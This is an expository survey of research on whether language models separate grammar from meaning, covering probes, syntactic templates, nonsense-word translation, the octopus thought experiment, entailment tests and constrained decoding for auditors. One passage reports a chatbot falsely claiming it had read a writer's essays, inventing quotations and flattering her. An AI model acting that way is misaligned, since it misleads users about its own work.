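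Leivada and six other colleagues ask in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) whether differences in probability specifically mark grammaticality. In general, they do not. Wang and colleagues note that string probability often separates plausible from implausible sentences better than it separates grammatical from ungrammatical ones. One of their test sets pairs "The actor won the award" with "The actor won the battle", and both are grammatical. The lower probability in a pair can come from an error or from an implausible meaning, and the minimal-pair method works because a linguist has already decided which it is. An auditor can use the method to check whether a model follows a rule that someone has written down, but not to discover the rules.

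Language models almost always produce grammatical sentences, even though their probabilities separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. This is possible because the ungrammatical strings have little probability in total, although many of them are individually more probable than some rare but well-formed sentence. In the illustration above, with an error rate of 1 in 100, about 99% of the strings drawn from the distribution would be grammatical, but the AUC would be only 0.70. An auditor who wants to know how often a model produces ungrammatical strings should therefore sample its output and check each string against a grammar.

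## Do models keep form and meaning apart when they process text?

A model's string probabilities mix grammar with plausibility, topic and style, but the model might keep whether a sentence is grammatical separate from whether it makes sense until the end of its processing. Some researchers look for this separation in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Others change the form or the meaning of the input and watch the output. The internal measurements suggest a partial separation, at least in larger models. The behavioral experiments show that models use form to work out meaning, and that a familiar sentence pattern can outweigh the words in it.

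### Finding grammaticality inside a model

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. They depend on the token and the text before it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from the activations. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, the activations contain information about that property.

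Li and Kim used one of the simplest kinds, the mass-mean probe. They averaged the activations for a set of grammatical sentences to get μ₁, and did the same for ungrammatical sentences to get μ₀. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

To classify a new sentence with activations x, the probe multiplies each number in θ by the matching number in x and adds up the products. If the sum, θ·x, is positive, it classifies the sentence as grammatical. Suppose a model had only two activations per sentence, averaging (2, 1) for grammatical sentences and (−2, −1) for ungrammatical ones. Then θ = (4, 2), and a sentence with activations (1, −1) is classified as grammatical because it scores 4 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 2. A probe this simple could hardly learn English grammar by itself, so any success mostly reflects what the model has already computed.

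Li and Kim took activations from the last layer at the sentence's final punctuation mark. They trained the probe on examples from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, then tested it on the 67 sets of sentences in BLiMP, each of which covers one grammatical contrast. The probe succeeded on a set if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least five percentage points. It succeeded on 9 of the 67 sets in the smallest model, with 14 million parameters, and on 63 in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. In each of the other 23 models, it succeeded on at least 27.

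A probe can succeed by this standard with modest accuracy. In the five models with the clearest signals, successful probes classified about 67% of English sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Wang and colleagues reported higher accuracy with a more flexible probe, trained on ordinary sentences and deliberately damaged ones. Li and Kim also used their probe to pick the better sentence in each minimal pair. Its accuracy ranged from 13 percentage points below that of string probability to 7 points above, and it did best in the larger models. Some contrasts were clearer in the activations of nearly every model, and others were clearer in the probabilities.

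The signal appears at the word where an error becomes clear, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". Li and Kim trained separate probes on such words and on the words just before them, and only the first set detected errors.

### Controls for probability, plausibility and truth

Grammatical sentences tend to be more probable than their ungrammatical counterparts, so a probe could succeed by detecting probability instead of grammaticality. Li and Kim tested this by training probes on unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that detected only probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and would have failed on new examples. Accuracy barely changed, and the largest average drop in any model was 3.2 percentage points.

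They also checked whether the probe was detecting sentences that are odd in some other way. SCaMP, a collection of test sentences, has an implausible version in which every sentence breaks a selectional rule, whether or not it is grammatical. One example is "sincerity may admire the boy". Probes trained on the plausible version were only about one percentage point less accurate on the implausible one. Of these tests, this one is the closest to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and its result supports Chomsky's separation.

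The separation isn't complete, however. Probes trained on one grammatical contrast succeeded on grammatical test sets in 56% of cases. On sets that contrast true with false sentences, plausible with implausible events, or sentences that differ in properties such as how easily one can picture them, they succeeded in about 11%. Probes trained on these other properties detected grammatical errors about equally rarely. Li and Kim therefore tried to remove the overlap. If φ is the difference vector for another property, then

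θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / φ·φ) φ

is the part of θ that has nothing in common with φ. The corrected probes detected grammatical errors about as well as the original ones. When Li and Kim instead removed what a probe shared with 26 other grammar probes, it could no longer detect errors. The method can therefore remove a signal, and the signal that mattered was common to different kinds of grammatical error.

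The same pattern appeared when probes trained on one kind of error were tested on others. Probes were more accurate on the kind they had seen, but excluding those cases hardly changed the overall success rate. Probes trained on English also detected errors in German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Chinese, though less often than probes trained on the language being tested. The gap was small in two Llama models and large in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so it is too early to claim a universal grammar signal.

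### A readable signal may go unused

A probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Suppose a model stores two numbers for each sentence and computes its next token from the first alone. If the second number tracks grammaticality, a probe could use it to classify every sentence correctly, yet changing that number would not change the output.

Timing is a similar problem, because once a model reaches the final punctuation mark, it can no longer change the sentence. A signal there can affect only what follows. The signal at the first wrong word also comes too late to change that word. Li and Kim did not test whether either signal affects what the model writes, and they say they do not know how a model comes to place a sentence on the grammatical or ungrammatical side.

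To find out what information a model uses, researchers have to interfere with it. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers switched off individual neurons, the small units that make up a network. They compared the neurons that affect grammar judgments of English sentences with those that affect judgments of the same sentences in nonsense words, called Jabberwocky sentences after Lewis Carroll's poem. The two groups overlapped significantly. They should have had little in common if the judgments depended on the meanings of English words, so the overlap suggests that some of the mechanism for judging grammar works without familiar words.

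Results on everyday reasoning were less favorable to separation. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested 46 language models and 142 people on questions such as what happens to soup on a table when someone turns on the stove. Both groups did well when the soup was on the stove, but often failed to conclude that soup on the table would get colder. The researchers found some neurons in the models that responded to a problem's abstract structure and others that responded to its particular content. Disturbing the content-sensitive neurons did more to change how closely a model's answers matched people's. The models contained the abstract information, but it was not the main cause of their human-like answers. The study does not concern grammar, but it shows that the difference between containing information and using it can matter in practice.

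### Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to associate a sentence pattern with a topic. They represented the pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, which they call a syntactic template. "Where is Paris located?" consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the same template but makes no sense. One trained model answered "France" to both.

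To study this under controlled conditions, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-2 models (trained them further) on 21,606 examples of facts drawn from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own template with deliberately neutral wording. A sentence about a country might link two items with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", while one about a genre might use "evidently shares an established relationship with". The model had to supply the second item.

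The researchers then tested five versions of each prompt. They used each version in its own domain, with the kind of fact it had accompanied in training, and across domains, for example by using the template for genres to ask about a country. The table gives the share of correct answers from the 13-billion-parameter Instruct model. The Paris questions only illustrate the versions; the scores come from other prompts.

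| Version | Illustration | Own domain | Across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent (random words, same template) | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase (same meaning, new template) | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

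The fall from 0.94 to 0.40 shows that the model had tied the facts to the form of the sentence. Two neutral sentences with nearly the same meaning gave very different results, but replacing words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the template and the kind of fact still matched.

Disfluent prompts, which put random words in the right pattern, succeeded only 13% of the time, much less often than the original wording. They did slightly better with the template from the wrong domain. These results show that the template was not enough by itself. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" is therefore a striking but unusual case in this experiment. A model might also answer "France" simply because it associates "Paris" with France.

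The drop across domains also calls for caution, because the neutral wording left little besides the template and the item itself to indicate whether the model should supply a country or a genre. In a sense, training had given each template a meaning, and a model that relied on that meaning was using the information it had. The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat form as a sign of content, but it does not show how often this happens in ordinary training.

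Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in models they had not fine-tuned. When classifying the sentiment of short texts from prompts that used synonyms, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 in the original domain and 0.48 outside it, while GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36. But the researchers had sorted the templates by whether the model answered correctly with the exact wording. A close variant of a prompt that worked will usually work too, so some of this drop follows from the sorting. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o had trained on the data, and they did not test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Their evidence for models they had not fine-tuned is therefore weaker than their evidence from fine-tuning. In addition, they found that the grammatical form of a request can influence whether a model refuses it.

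### Breaking grammar without breaking sense

A system with separate control over grammar and meaning should be able to break either one on request. Lupyan (2025) says in *Large language models have learned to use language* that models without post-training can write implausible sentences such as "A cat barks at the dog" but struggle to write ungrammatical ones.

Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, saw something similar in OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a reasoning model. They asked it for a complex and unmistakably ungrammatical sentence, and it wrote one that was surreal but grammatical. When they asked it to break any rule of syntax, it wrote "Who did who see?", which they consider grammatical. This is debatable, because many linguists reject the similar "What did who buy?". The model did write ungrammatical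 sentences after the researchers corrected it.

These tests used a handful of prompts, each repeated three times, on a model that newer ones have long surpassed. A model's failure to write bad grammar may also be weak evidence of how it represents grammar. Even a fluent speaker can find it hard to imitate a beginner's mistakes, and nearly all of a model's training rewards fluent text.

### Meaning from nonsense words

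In Chomsky's scheme, the grammar supplies a structure, and the interpretation works on it. Removing the meanings of the words but keeping the structure shows how much the structure alone can convey. The psychologist Gary Lupyan and the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas replaced most nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in English texts with random nonsense words. They kept the word order, endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", and small words such as "the" and "of", then asked language models to translate the result into normal English.

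Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) report in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* that one model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". The original sentence was "He dragged a second chair". The nonsense sentence alone could mean almost anything, but the model also had the surrounding paragraph, which was largely in nonsense words too. The text was unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have recalled it from training.

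Another example came from a sports article that the researchers used on the day it appeared. The model correctly translated "88 plonges for 884 spelchs" as "88 receptions for 884 yards", which describes a football player's season, but it mistook the Steelers and the Dolphins for the Giants and the Eagles. The numbers were still in the text, so the model could use more than grammar.

Sometimes the recovered meaning was wrong but coherent. A post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon was safe to eat raw became a question about the safety of MSG from a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored only the word "Netherlands", the translation became a question about Dutch smoked beef. The structure preserved the situation, a shopper worried about a food, and the model filled in details that fit. A reader who saw only the translation could not tell which details came from the original.

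Lupyan and Yang (2026), in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, measured the effect with GPT-5.1 on 150 passages of fiction, screenplays and recorded speech. They scored each translation by its similarity in meaning to the original, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The translations averaged 0.59 against their originals and 0.43 against unrelated passages of the same genre, a clear but moderate gain. The most impressive examples are not typical. The passage that scored 0.99 was an excerpt from *Great Expectations*, which the model had certainly seen in training. On nine pairs of passages matched by topic, familiar texts averaged 0.69 and new ones 0.61, but the sample was too small for that difference to be reliable.

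In one variation, the researchers replaced every content word with "BLANK", so repeated nonsense words could no longer serve as clues. The average score still did not fall. One model correctly translated "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK" as a sentence about federal and state law. Scores did fall when the researchers removed punctuation, capital letters and numerals, or auxiliary verbs and prepositions.

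Lupyan and Yang conclude that a system with this ability cannot have "firewalls" between syntax, word meaning and knowledge of the world. The results show that these sources of information work together but do not rule out separate stages. A system could first identify the structure of each sentence and then use its knowledge of the world to guess what would fit. Only reasoning models did the task well. Ordinary instruction-tuned models did it badly, and models without post-training could not do it at all. The successful models may have alternated between guessing the topic and guessing particular words, but Lupyan and Yang acknowledge that they have only a vague idea of the mechanism.

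The opposite experiment keeps many of the words but destroys the grammar. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave models short passages rewritten as a mix of scattered words, code fragments and stray symbols that looks like noise to people. They then asked questions about the content in ordinary English. The table shows the average accuracy of five models that were not used to construct the noisy versions.

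| Version of the passage | Facts about invented entities | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Normal English | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Noisy version | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

The models could thus often recover a message from a string that no English grammar would generate. This differs from Chomsky's scheme, but people can also make sense of broken sentences, so the difference may be more between an idealized grammar and any actual reader, whether person or model. An audit therefore cannot use a check for well-formed English to filter for meaningful text, because some strings that fail the check will still mean something to a model.

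### Following the rules of an invented language

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) reversed the task. Models had to produce an unfamiliar form from an English description of its rules, without examples, rather than recover meaning from an unfamiliar form. The study used GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without post-training, and a Qwen model with and without its reasoning mode. Each produced 50 responses per task.

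One task used pairs of letters that are rare in English. Some prompts described a new language made from these pairs and asked for a story in it. Others listed the same pairs but asked for a story in English, and a third group asked for an English story without mentioning the pairs. If models merely repeated letter pairs from the prompt, the first two groups should have had similar results. The median share of rare letter pairs in GPT-4o's stories was 57% when the prompt asked for the new language, 0.2% when it only listed the pairs, and zero when it left them out. OLMo and Qwen in its reasoning mode showed the same order. The Llama model did not reliably distinguish between using the pairs and mentioning them.

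This shows that the meaning of an instruction can override familiar spelling. The test only counted letters and would have passed meaningless strings of rare pairs, so it doesn't show that the stories meant anything. Mentioning the pairs slightly increased their use in English stories, so the models did not fully separate the instruction from the letters in it.

In a second task, the models had to use two verbs where English would have one, marking the extra verb with the ending "-qw". All the models produced double verbs. When the instructions stressed that the extra verb should be unrelated to the main one, the verbs in each pair became less similar in meaning. The rule about form and the rule about meaning had separate effects on the output.

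The translation tasks were a better test of whether the models could preserve a message, because they had answer keys. The tasks combined new words, endings and word orders, and in the harder one, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Some models still produced exact matches on the harder task, though others did no better than random strings. Zimmerman and colleagues take this as evidence against the claim that models only reproduce surface patterns from their training data. They present it as proof that models can abstract beyond those patterns, but do not claim to have measured how reliably they do so.

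Models can also learn invented languages from examples. *ConlangBench* (2026) trained the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B on sentences paired with their English translations. The model learned all eight languages in the study, including Lojban and Toki Pona, whose designs differ greatly from those of natural languages. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, so speakers must combine basic terms to describe most things. Translation into English scored lowest for Toki Pona. A likely reason is that one Toki Pona phrase can correspond to many English ones. If so, even perfect command of the grammar would not recover the missing detail.

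### Comparing the representations of different models

If structure and word meaning contributed independently to a model's representations, removing both should do about as much damage as the two separate removals added together. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Wu and Khosla (2026) took 16 models and measured how far apart each model's activations were for every pair of sentences. Two models agree if the pairs far apart in one are also far apart in the other. An agreement score of 1 means that both models rank the pairs in the same order, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

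Agreement was highest for natural sentences, and it was still about 0.48 after the researchers replaced one word with a nonsense word. It was 0.38 for lists of real words without sentence structure, 0.34 for Jabberwocky sentences, and 0.31 for lists of nonsense words. Real words therefore raised agreement by 0.07 in lists, but by at least about 0.14 in sentences. Words and structure seem to contribute more together than separately, although this is not a precise test because correlations are not strictly additive.

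These figures compare models with one another, so they can't show whether any one model separates form from meaning. Two models might both separate them perfectly but represent nonsense words differently, and so disagree. The measure can also miss important differences in meaning, such as who did what to whom. Agreement hardly changed when the two models received pairs such as "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president", although changing a negative statement into a positive one reduced it from 0.43 to 0.18.

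### What would count as separation

Probing can show that grammatical information is available separately from plausibility, and in larger models it mostly is. Testing whether a model also uses that information separately requires a different experiment. One could add θ to a model's activations, or subtract it, as the model writes, then check whether the grammar of the text changes while its meaning stays the same. Other researchers have steered models this way with directions for other properties. If both grammar and meaning changed, θ would still be useful for identifying grammatical sentences, but it would not control grammar separately from meaning.

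None of the experiments shows a model finishing its processing of grammar before it starts processing meaning. Experiments with nonsense words and scrambled text show that models can work from incomplete evidence about grammar or meaning, but not the order in which they process the two. Changing a prompt's form or meaning shows whether the two affect the output independently, and in Shaib and colleagues' fine-tuned models they did not.

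An auditor who wants to know how a model responds to a particular meaning has to express that meaning in several grammatical forms, because a correct answer to one wording may depend on the sentence pattern. The auditor should also keep the pattern and change the meaning. If the model gives the same answer to a question and to its opposite, those answers are not evidence that it understood either.

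## Can meaning be recovered from a distribution over text?

People rarely write "I have two cats. I have a cat." The sentences are grammatical and consistent, but the second is pointless because it follows from the first. A model that predicts text well should give this pair a low probability because of how the sentences' meanings are related. This is a problem for an audit that first establishes what a model can produce and only then considers what the output means. If the probabilities already reflect these relations, nobody can fully describe what the model tends to produce without also describing meaning.

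### The octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and Koller (2020), makes the best-known argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. It defines form as any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between forms and something outside language. Formally, meaning is a set of pairs M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents, the purposes for which people use them. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it, which listeners do with the help of its conventional meaning, the meaning it keeps across all uses. "It's cold in here" always describes a temperature, but a speaker may intend it as a request to close the window. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only on form can learn neither kind of meaning.

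In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at statistics taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to write that after similar messages. Then a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has never connected the words "bear" or "stick" with anything in the world. Bender and Koller add that its earlier replies made sense only because A interpreted them.

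Bender and Koller also tried the bear message on GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice in such situations, which counts against the prediction that a system like the octopus would fail. Futrell and Mahowald find it hard to maintain that models capable of long, coherent conversations do not understand language at all. But current chatbots have learned from more than the form of text. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained to predict strings, and they accept that other data could supply what is missing. In one of their examples, a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, but no inputs or outputs, has to run a program. They concede that the code would include unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner equipped to interpret these tests would have partial access to meaning. Post-training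 that rewards code for passing tests, or answers for satisfying people, plausibly provides more of this access.

### Public convention and reference

Even if a model had learned nothing about meaning, its output could still have one. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Chatbot output is meaningful.
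2. Output is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

Bender and three colleagues reject the first claim in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", which describes the apparent meaning as the reader's illusion. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, which they think is false of people as well. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and regard ChatGPT as a full cognitive agent.

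Their evidence includes slips of the tongue. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake. The answer still means that rats belong to Felidae, so it is false and the contestant loses the point. Similarly, suppose a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child, "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse tests a patient at four, the nurse can fairly claim to have followed instructions.

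On this view, public convention gives a word its meaning, and causal history determines which word someone has used. English has two words spelled "racket", one for a noise and one for sports equipment, and the second came from Arabic through French. Speakers learn both from other speakers and select one when they talk. Stone and Stojnić argue that a model trained on human text learns to distinguish the two words as speakers do, so its output also results from selecting one of them. If a wave happened to leave the same letters in the sand, they would not be a word, because the wave would not have selected one.

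A causal history can also connect words to things their users have never encountered. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a name refers to someone through a chain of speakers going back to when that person was named. People today can talk about Napoleon without having met him, so the octopus's lack of contact with bears would not by itself prevent its word "bear" from referring to them. But Kripke's account still depends on intentions, because each new speaker must intend to keep the name's reference.

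Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald raised this problem with an invented name. They asked GPT-4 to rename a historical figure, and it wrote about a "Marion Starlight" whose life matches Robespierre's. They concluded that the name could refer to Robespierre only if GPT-4 intended it to. Stone and Stojnić disagree. They think that if a person had confused the facts and written the same text intending to describe another revolutionary, Paul Barras, it would still be about Robespierre. This is less convincing than the quiz example, because one could also say that the writer had described Barras incorrectly.

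Words like "she" and "that" are harder for their theory, because most philosophers hold that the speaker's intention determines what these words refer to. Stone and Stojnić argue that conventions determine this too. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", which readers find odd because the parallel structure makes "her" refer to Reagan, although Thatcher would make more sense. This part of their account depends on a disputed theory of pronouns, but their argument about ordinary words does not.

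The "problematic" in their title refers to cases like that of the writer Amanda Guinzburg, who asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help choose among her essays. It told her it had read every word, but it had not retrieved the texts, and it quoted lines she had never written. One can call these statements false only if they mean something. Stone and Stojnić add that true statements would not have solved every problem, since extravagant flattery could still manipulate a user whose essays really were stunning.

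Bender and Koller agree with Stone and Stojnić that A reads the octopus's messages with the conventional meanings of English, but they disagree about whether the messages have those meanings or A supplies them. Someone who acts on the messages would do the same thing either way.

### Reading entailment from probabilities

Conceptual-role or inferentialist theories hold that the meaning of a sentence is largely its role in reasoning, that is, what follows from it and what it follows from. These roles relate sentences to other sentences, so text could in principle reveal them. The linguist Zellig Harris suggested in 1954 that patterns in which sentences occur together could be data for a theory of meaning.

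Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) formalized a version of this idea in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. They start with a set of possible worlds, or ways things could be. Let ⟦x⟧ be the set of worlds in which sentence x is true. Then x entails y if ⟦x⟧ ⊆ ⟦y⟧, that is, if y is true in every world where x is true. Suppose John has between zero and three cats, which gives four possible worlds. "John has at least two cats" is true in two of them. "John has a cat" is true in those two and one more, so the first sentence entails the second.

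Each writer has beliefs that correspond to one world, w. A model sees only the combined text of all writers, in which a text z has probability

p(z) = Σ_w p(w) × p(z | w).

An ideal model knows p(z) exactly but is never told w. Merrill and colleagues first assume that each writer chooses at random among the sentences that are true in their world. In that case, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where xy is a text that begins with x followed by y. For example, let A be "John has a cat" and B "John has at least two cats". Suppose that the four worlds are equally common and that a writer can always choose to stop instead. Writers then have three options if John has two or three cats, and two options if he has one:

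```
p(BA) = 1/18    p(BB) = 1/18      equal: B entails A
p(AB) = 1/18    p(AA) = 17/144    unequal: A does not entail B
```

The test works because every world that permits x followed by y also permits x twice. The two probabilities can therefore be equal only if no world makes x true and y false.

Since real people do not choose true sentences at random, the main theorem uses a more realistic model. The philosopher Paul Grice held that cooperative speakers try to be truthful and informative without saying too much. After writing x, a "Gricean" speaker in world w continues with y with a probability proportional to

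exp(α × I(y | x; w) − c(y)),

where I is the information that y adds for a reader who already has x, c is the cost of y, such as its length, and the positive number α is the weight that the speaker gives to information. The theorem also assumes that the costs of successive sentences add up and that readers fully absorb everything they read. A sentence that follows from x therefore adds no information.

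Let $ stand for the end of the text. The theorem states that x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$).

The right-hand side compares repeating y with stopping after y. The repetition adds nothing, so this ratio depends only on the effort of writing y. The left-hand side makes the same comparison after x. Suppose that, after "I have a cat", writers are a thousand times as likely to stop as to repeat the sentence. If "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", they should also be a thousand times as likely to stop after "I have two cats" as to continue with "I have a cat". "One is orange" would follow "I have two cats" much more often than it would follow itself, because it adds something new to "I have two cats".

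The "only if" part holds, but Merrill and colleagues published an erratum correcting the "if" part. The two ratios can also be equal when y nearly contradicts x. "I have never fed an animal" could be true of someone with two cats, but rarely is. Suppose it is true in one in a hundred of the worlds where x is true, and that writers in those worlds are a hundred times as likely to write it as to write a redundant sentence of the same cost. If writers in the other ninety-nine never write it, it is as common on average as a redundant sentence, and the test wrongly classifies it as entailed. The original proof did not account for high and low values cancelling out.

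The test also requires very accurate probabilities. Merrill and colleagues estimated that if these came from counting sentences in a corpus, testing four-word sentences would take a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. Each additional word multiplies the requirement by about 21, so ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷. A model could also estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen. In a simulation with three worlds and seven possible utterances, a simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two did better than counting. But the researchers doubted that real language models would succeed, because the test depends on p(yy), and people so rarely repeat a sentence that training does little to make a model's estimate of this probability accurate.

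They also proved that text probabilities determine a relation such as entailment if any two assignments of meaning that differ in that relation would lead speakers to produce at least one text with different probabilities. This result covers far more than Gricean speakers, but the proof doesn't show how to find the relation, and there may be no computable method for doing so.

These results do not refute Bender and Koller's argument, because entailment is a relation between sentences. Someone could know every entailment in English, including that anyone with two cats has a cat, and still be unable to find the cat in a photograph. In a similar example from Bender and Koller, a model trained separately on text and unlabeled photos has to answer questions about a picture. Whether the theorem shows that text contains meaning depends on whether meaning includes this connection between language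 and the world.

### The test on real models

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on models from six families, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. They used the logarithm of the two ratios to give each sentence pair a score:

Ê(x, y) = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$).

According to the theory, the score should be near zero if x entails y and generally higher if y adds something new. The researchers compared the score with human labels in four large collections of sentence pairs. It distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance and better than a baseline based on sentence length, though far from perfectly. But entailed sentences tended to have higher scores, the opposite of what the theory predicts, which means they were more likely to come after x than the theory allows. The reversal remained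 when the researchers left out contradictions.

The reversed test worked better in models that predicted text better. In one 12-billion-parameter model, its accuracy on three of the collections rose sharply after about a billion tokens of training. In smaller sets of sentences about particular constructions, the reversed test worked for passives and for "all" and "some", but the original direction was better for "and" and "or", and mostly better for numbers.

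One explanation for the reversal is that people repeat themselves more than Gricean speakers would. Merrill and colleagues searched books, news, reviews and other texts for sentences that followed logically from the five before them. The share of such sentences ranged from 0.24% in Wikipedia to 1.88% in a collection of news articles. Even on cautious assumptions, Gricean speakers would write only about one in every 20,000 sentences this way. About 44% of the examples were repetitions, such as a reviewer's complaint about a lemon in a beer followed by "Not an orange- a lemon." Another 36% were summaries or conclusions.

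Repetition for the sake of inattentive readers probably does not explain the reversal. If it did, repeating x several times before y should have restored the original direction, because the reader would certainly have understood x by then. Instead, the reversed test worked even better. The researchers prefer an explanation based on summaries and conclusions. If Δ(x, y) is the amount by which x reduces the effort of processing y, the measured score becomes

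Ê(x, y) = E(x, y) + Δ(x, y) − Δ(y, y),

where E is the score that the original theory predicts. A good argument makes its conclusion easier to process, so Δ(x, y) could be large when x entails y. But this account does not yet predict which constructions will reverse the test. The models might also misestimate the probabilities in some systematic way.

A simpler possibility is that entailed sentences often share words and a topic with the sentence before them, which would raise their probability even in a model that is not sensitive to entailment. Bender and Koller had already cited research showing that the language model BERT relied on such overlap in one of the four collections. The results are therefore good evidence that probabilities carry information related to entailment, but weaker evidence that they reflect entailment itself.

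The reversal also limits what an auditor can do with the test. The researchers found the reversal only because they had human labels. Without labels, an auditor would not know whether a high score for a given construction meant that one sentence followed from the other. An auditor can calculate the probability of "I have two cats. I have a cat." without interpreting the sentences, but has to know what they mean to explain why the probability is low.

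### Which kind of meaning an audit needs

ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it had read every word of her essays. An auditor would need different evidence to determine whether that sentence had a public meaning, whether the model represented that meaning, and whether the model intended to convey it.

An audit of output needs only the public meaning. English and the preceding conversation determine what the sentence claims, and a record of which files the system opened can show whether the claim is true. The same applies to dangerous instructions. If the octopus had sent A a working design for a catapult, A could have built it whether or not the octopus understood the design.

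Whether the model represents the meaning matters more for predicting its answers to untested prompts. A model that represents entailment may recognize the same inference in unfamiliar wording, while one that relies on shared words may not. The entailment scores show at most that a model's probabilities are sensitive to entailment, not that the model uses it elsewhere.

Intention matters if the auditor wants to know whether a false statement was a lie. Stone and Stojnić doubt that chatbots have the intentions that lying requires. Training rewards particular texts in particular conversations, but it isn't guaranteed to consistently favor texts that convey a given claim. Cappelen and Dever would disagree, but an output audit doesn't need to settle the matter, because a false statement can mislead a user even if nobody intended it to.

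Judging public meaning still requires care because readers readily supply what a text leaves out. "Cool idea, great job!" is a meaningful reply to A's instructions, but it is no evidence that anyone could follow them.

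## What happens when a formal grammar is imposed on a model's output?

A language model has no separate list of rules, but the software that runs it can add one. In constrained decoding, a program checks possible next tokens against a formal grammar and removes those that would break it. Developers use this mainly when another program has to read the output, because a single missing bracket can make a file unreadable. This is closer to Chomsky's account than anything found inside a model so far, because an explicit grammar determines which strings are well-formed. Constrained decoding guarantees that the output is well-formed but not that its content is correct, and it can change which content the model is likely to produce.

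### Masking one token at a time

An ordinary parser, a program that works out how a grammar derives a string, needs the complete string. Constrained decoding needs an incremental parser, which can tell whether an unfinished string has any valid continuation. Take the nine-rule grammar for "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. Once the model has written "colorless green", the software goes through four steps:

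1. The parser updates its state, a record of where the text stands in the grammar. Here it is inside a noun phrase that still lacks a noun.
2. From that state, the parser works out the permitted next tokens: "colorless", "green" and "ideas".
3. The software masks all other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero.
4. It renormalizes the rest, dividing each probability by their total so that they again add up to 1.

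Suppose the model gave "ideas" a probability of 0.3, "colorless" 0.06 and "green" 0.04, and spread the other 0.6 over the rest of its vocabulary. The probabilities of these three permitted tokens total 0.4, so the software divides each by 0.4 to get 0.75, 0.15 and 0.1. It then draws one of the three, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

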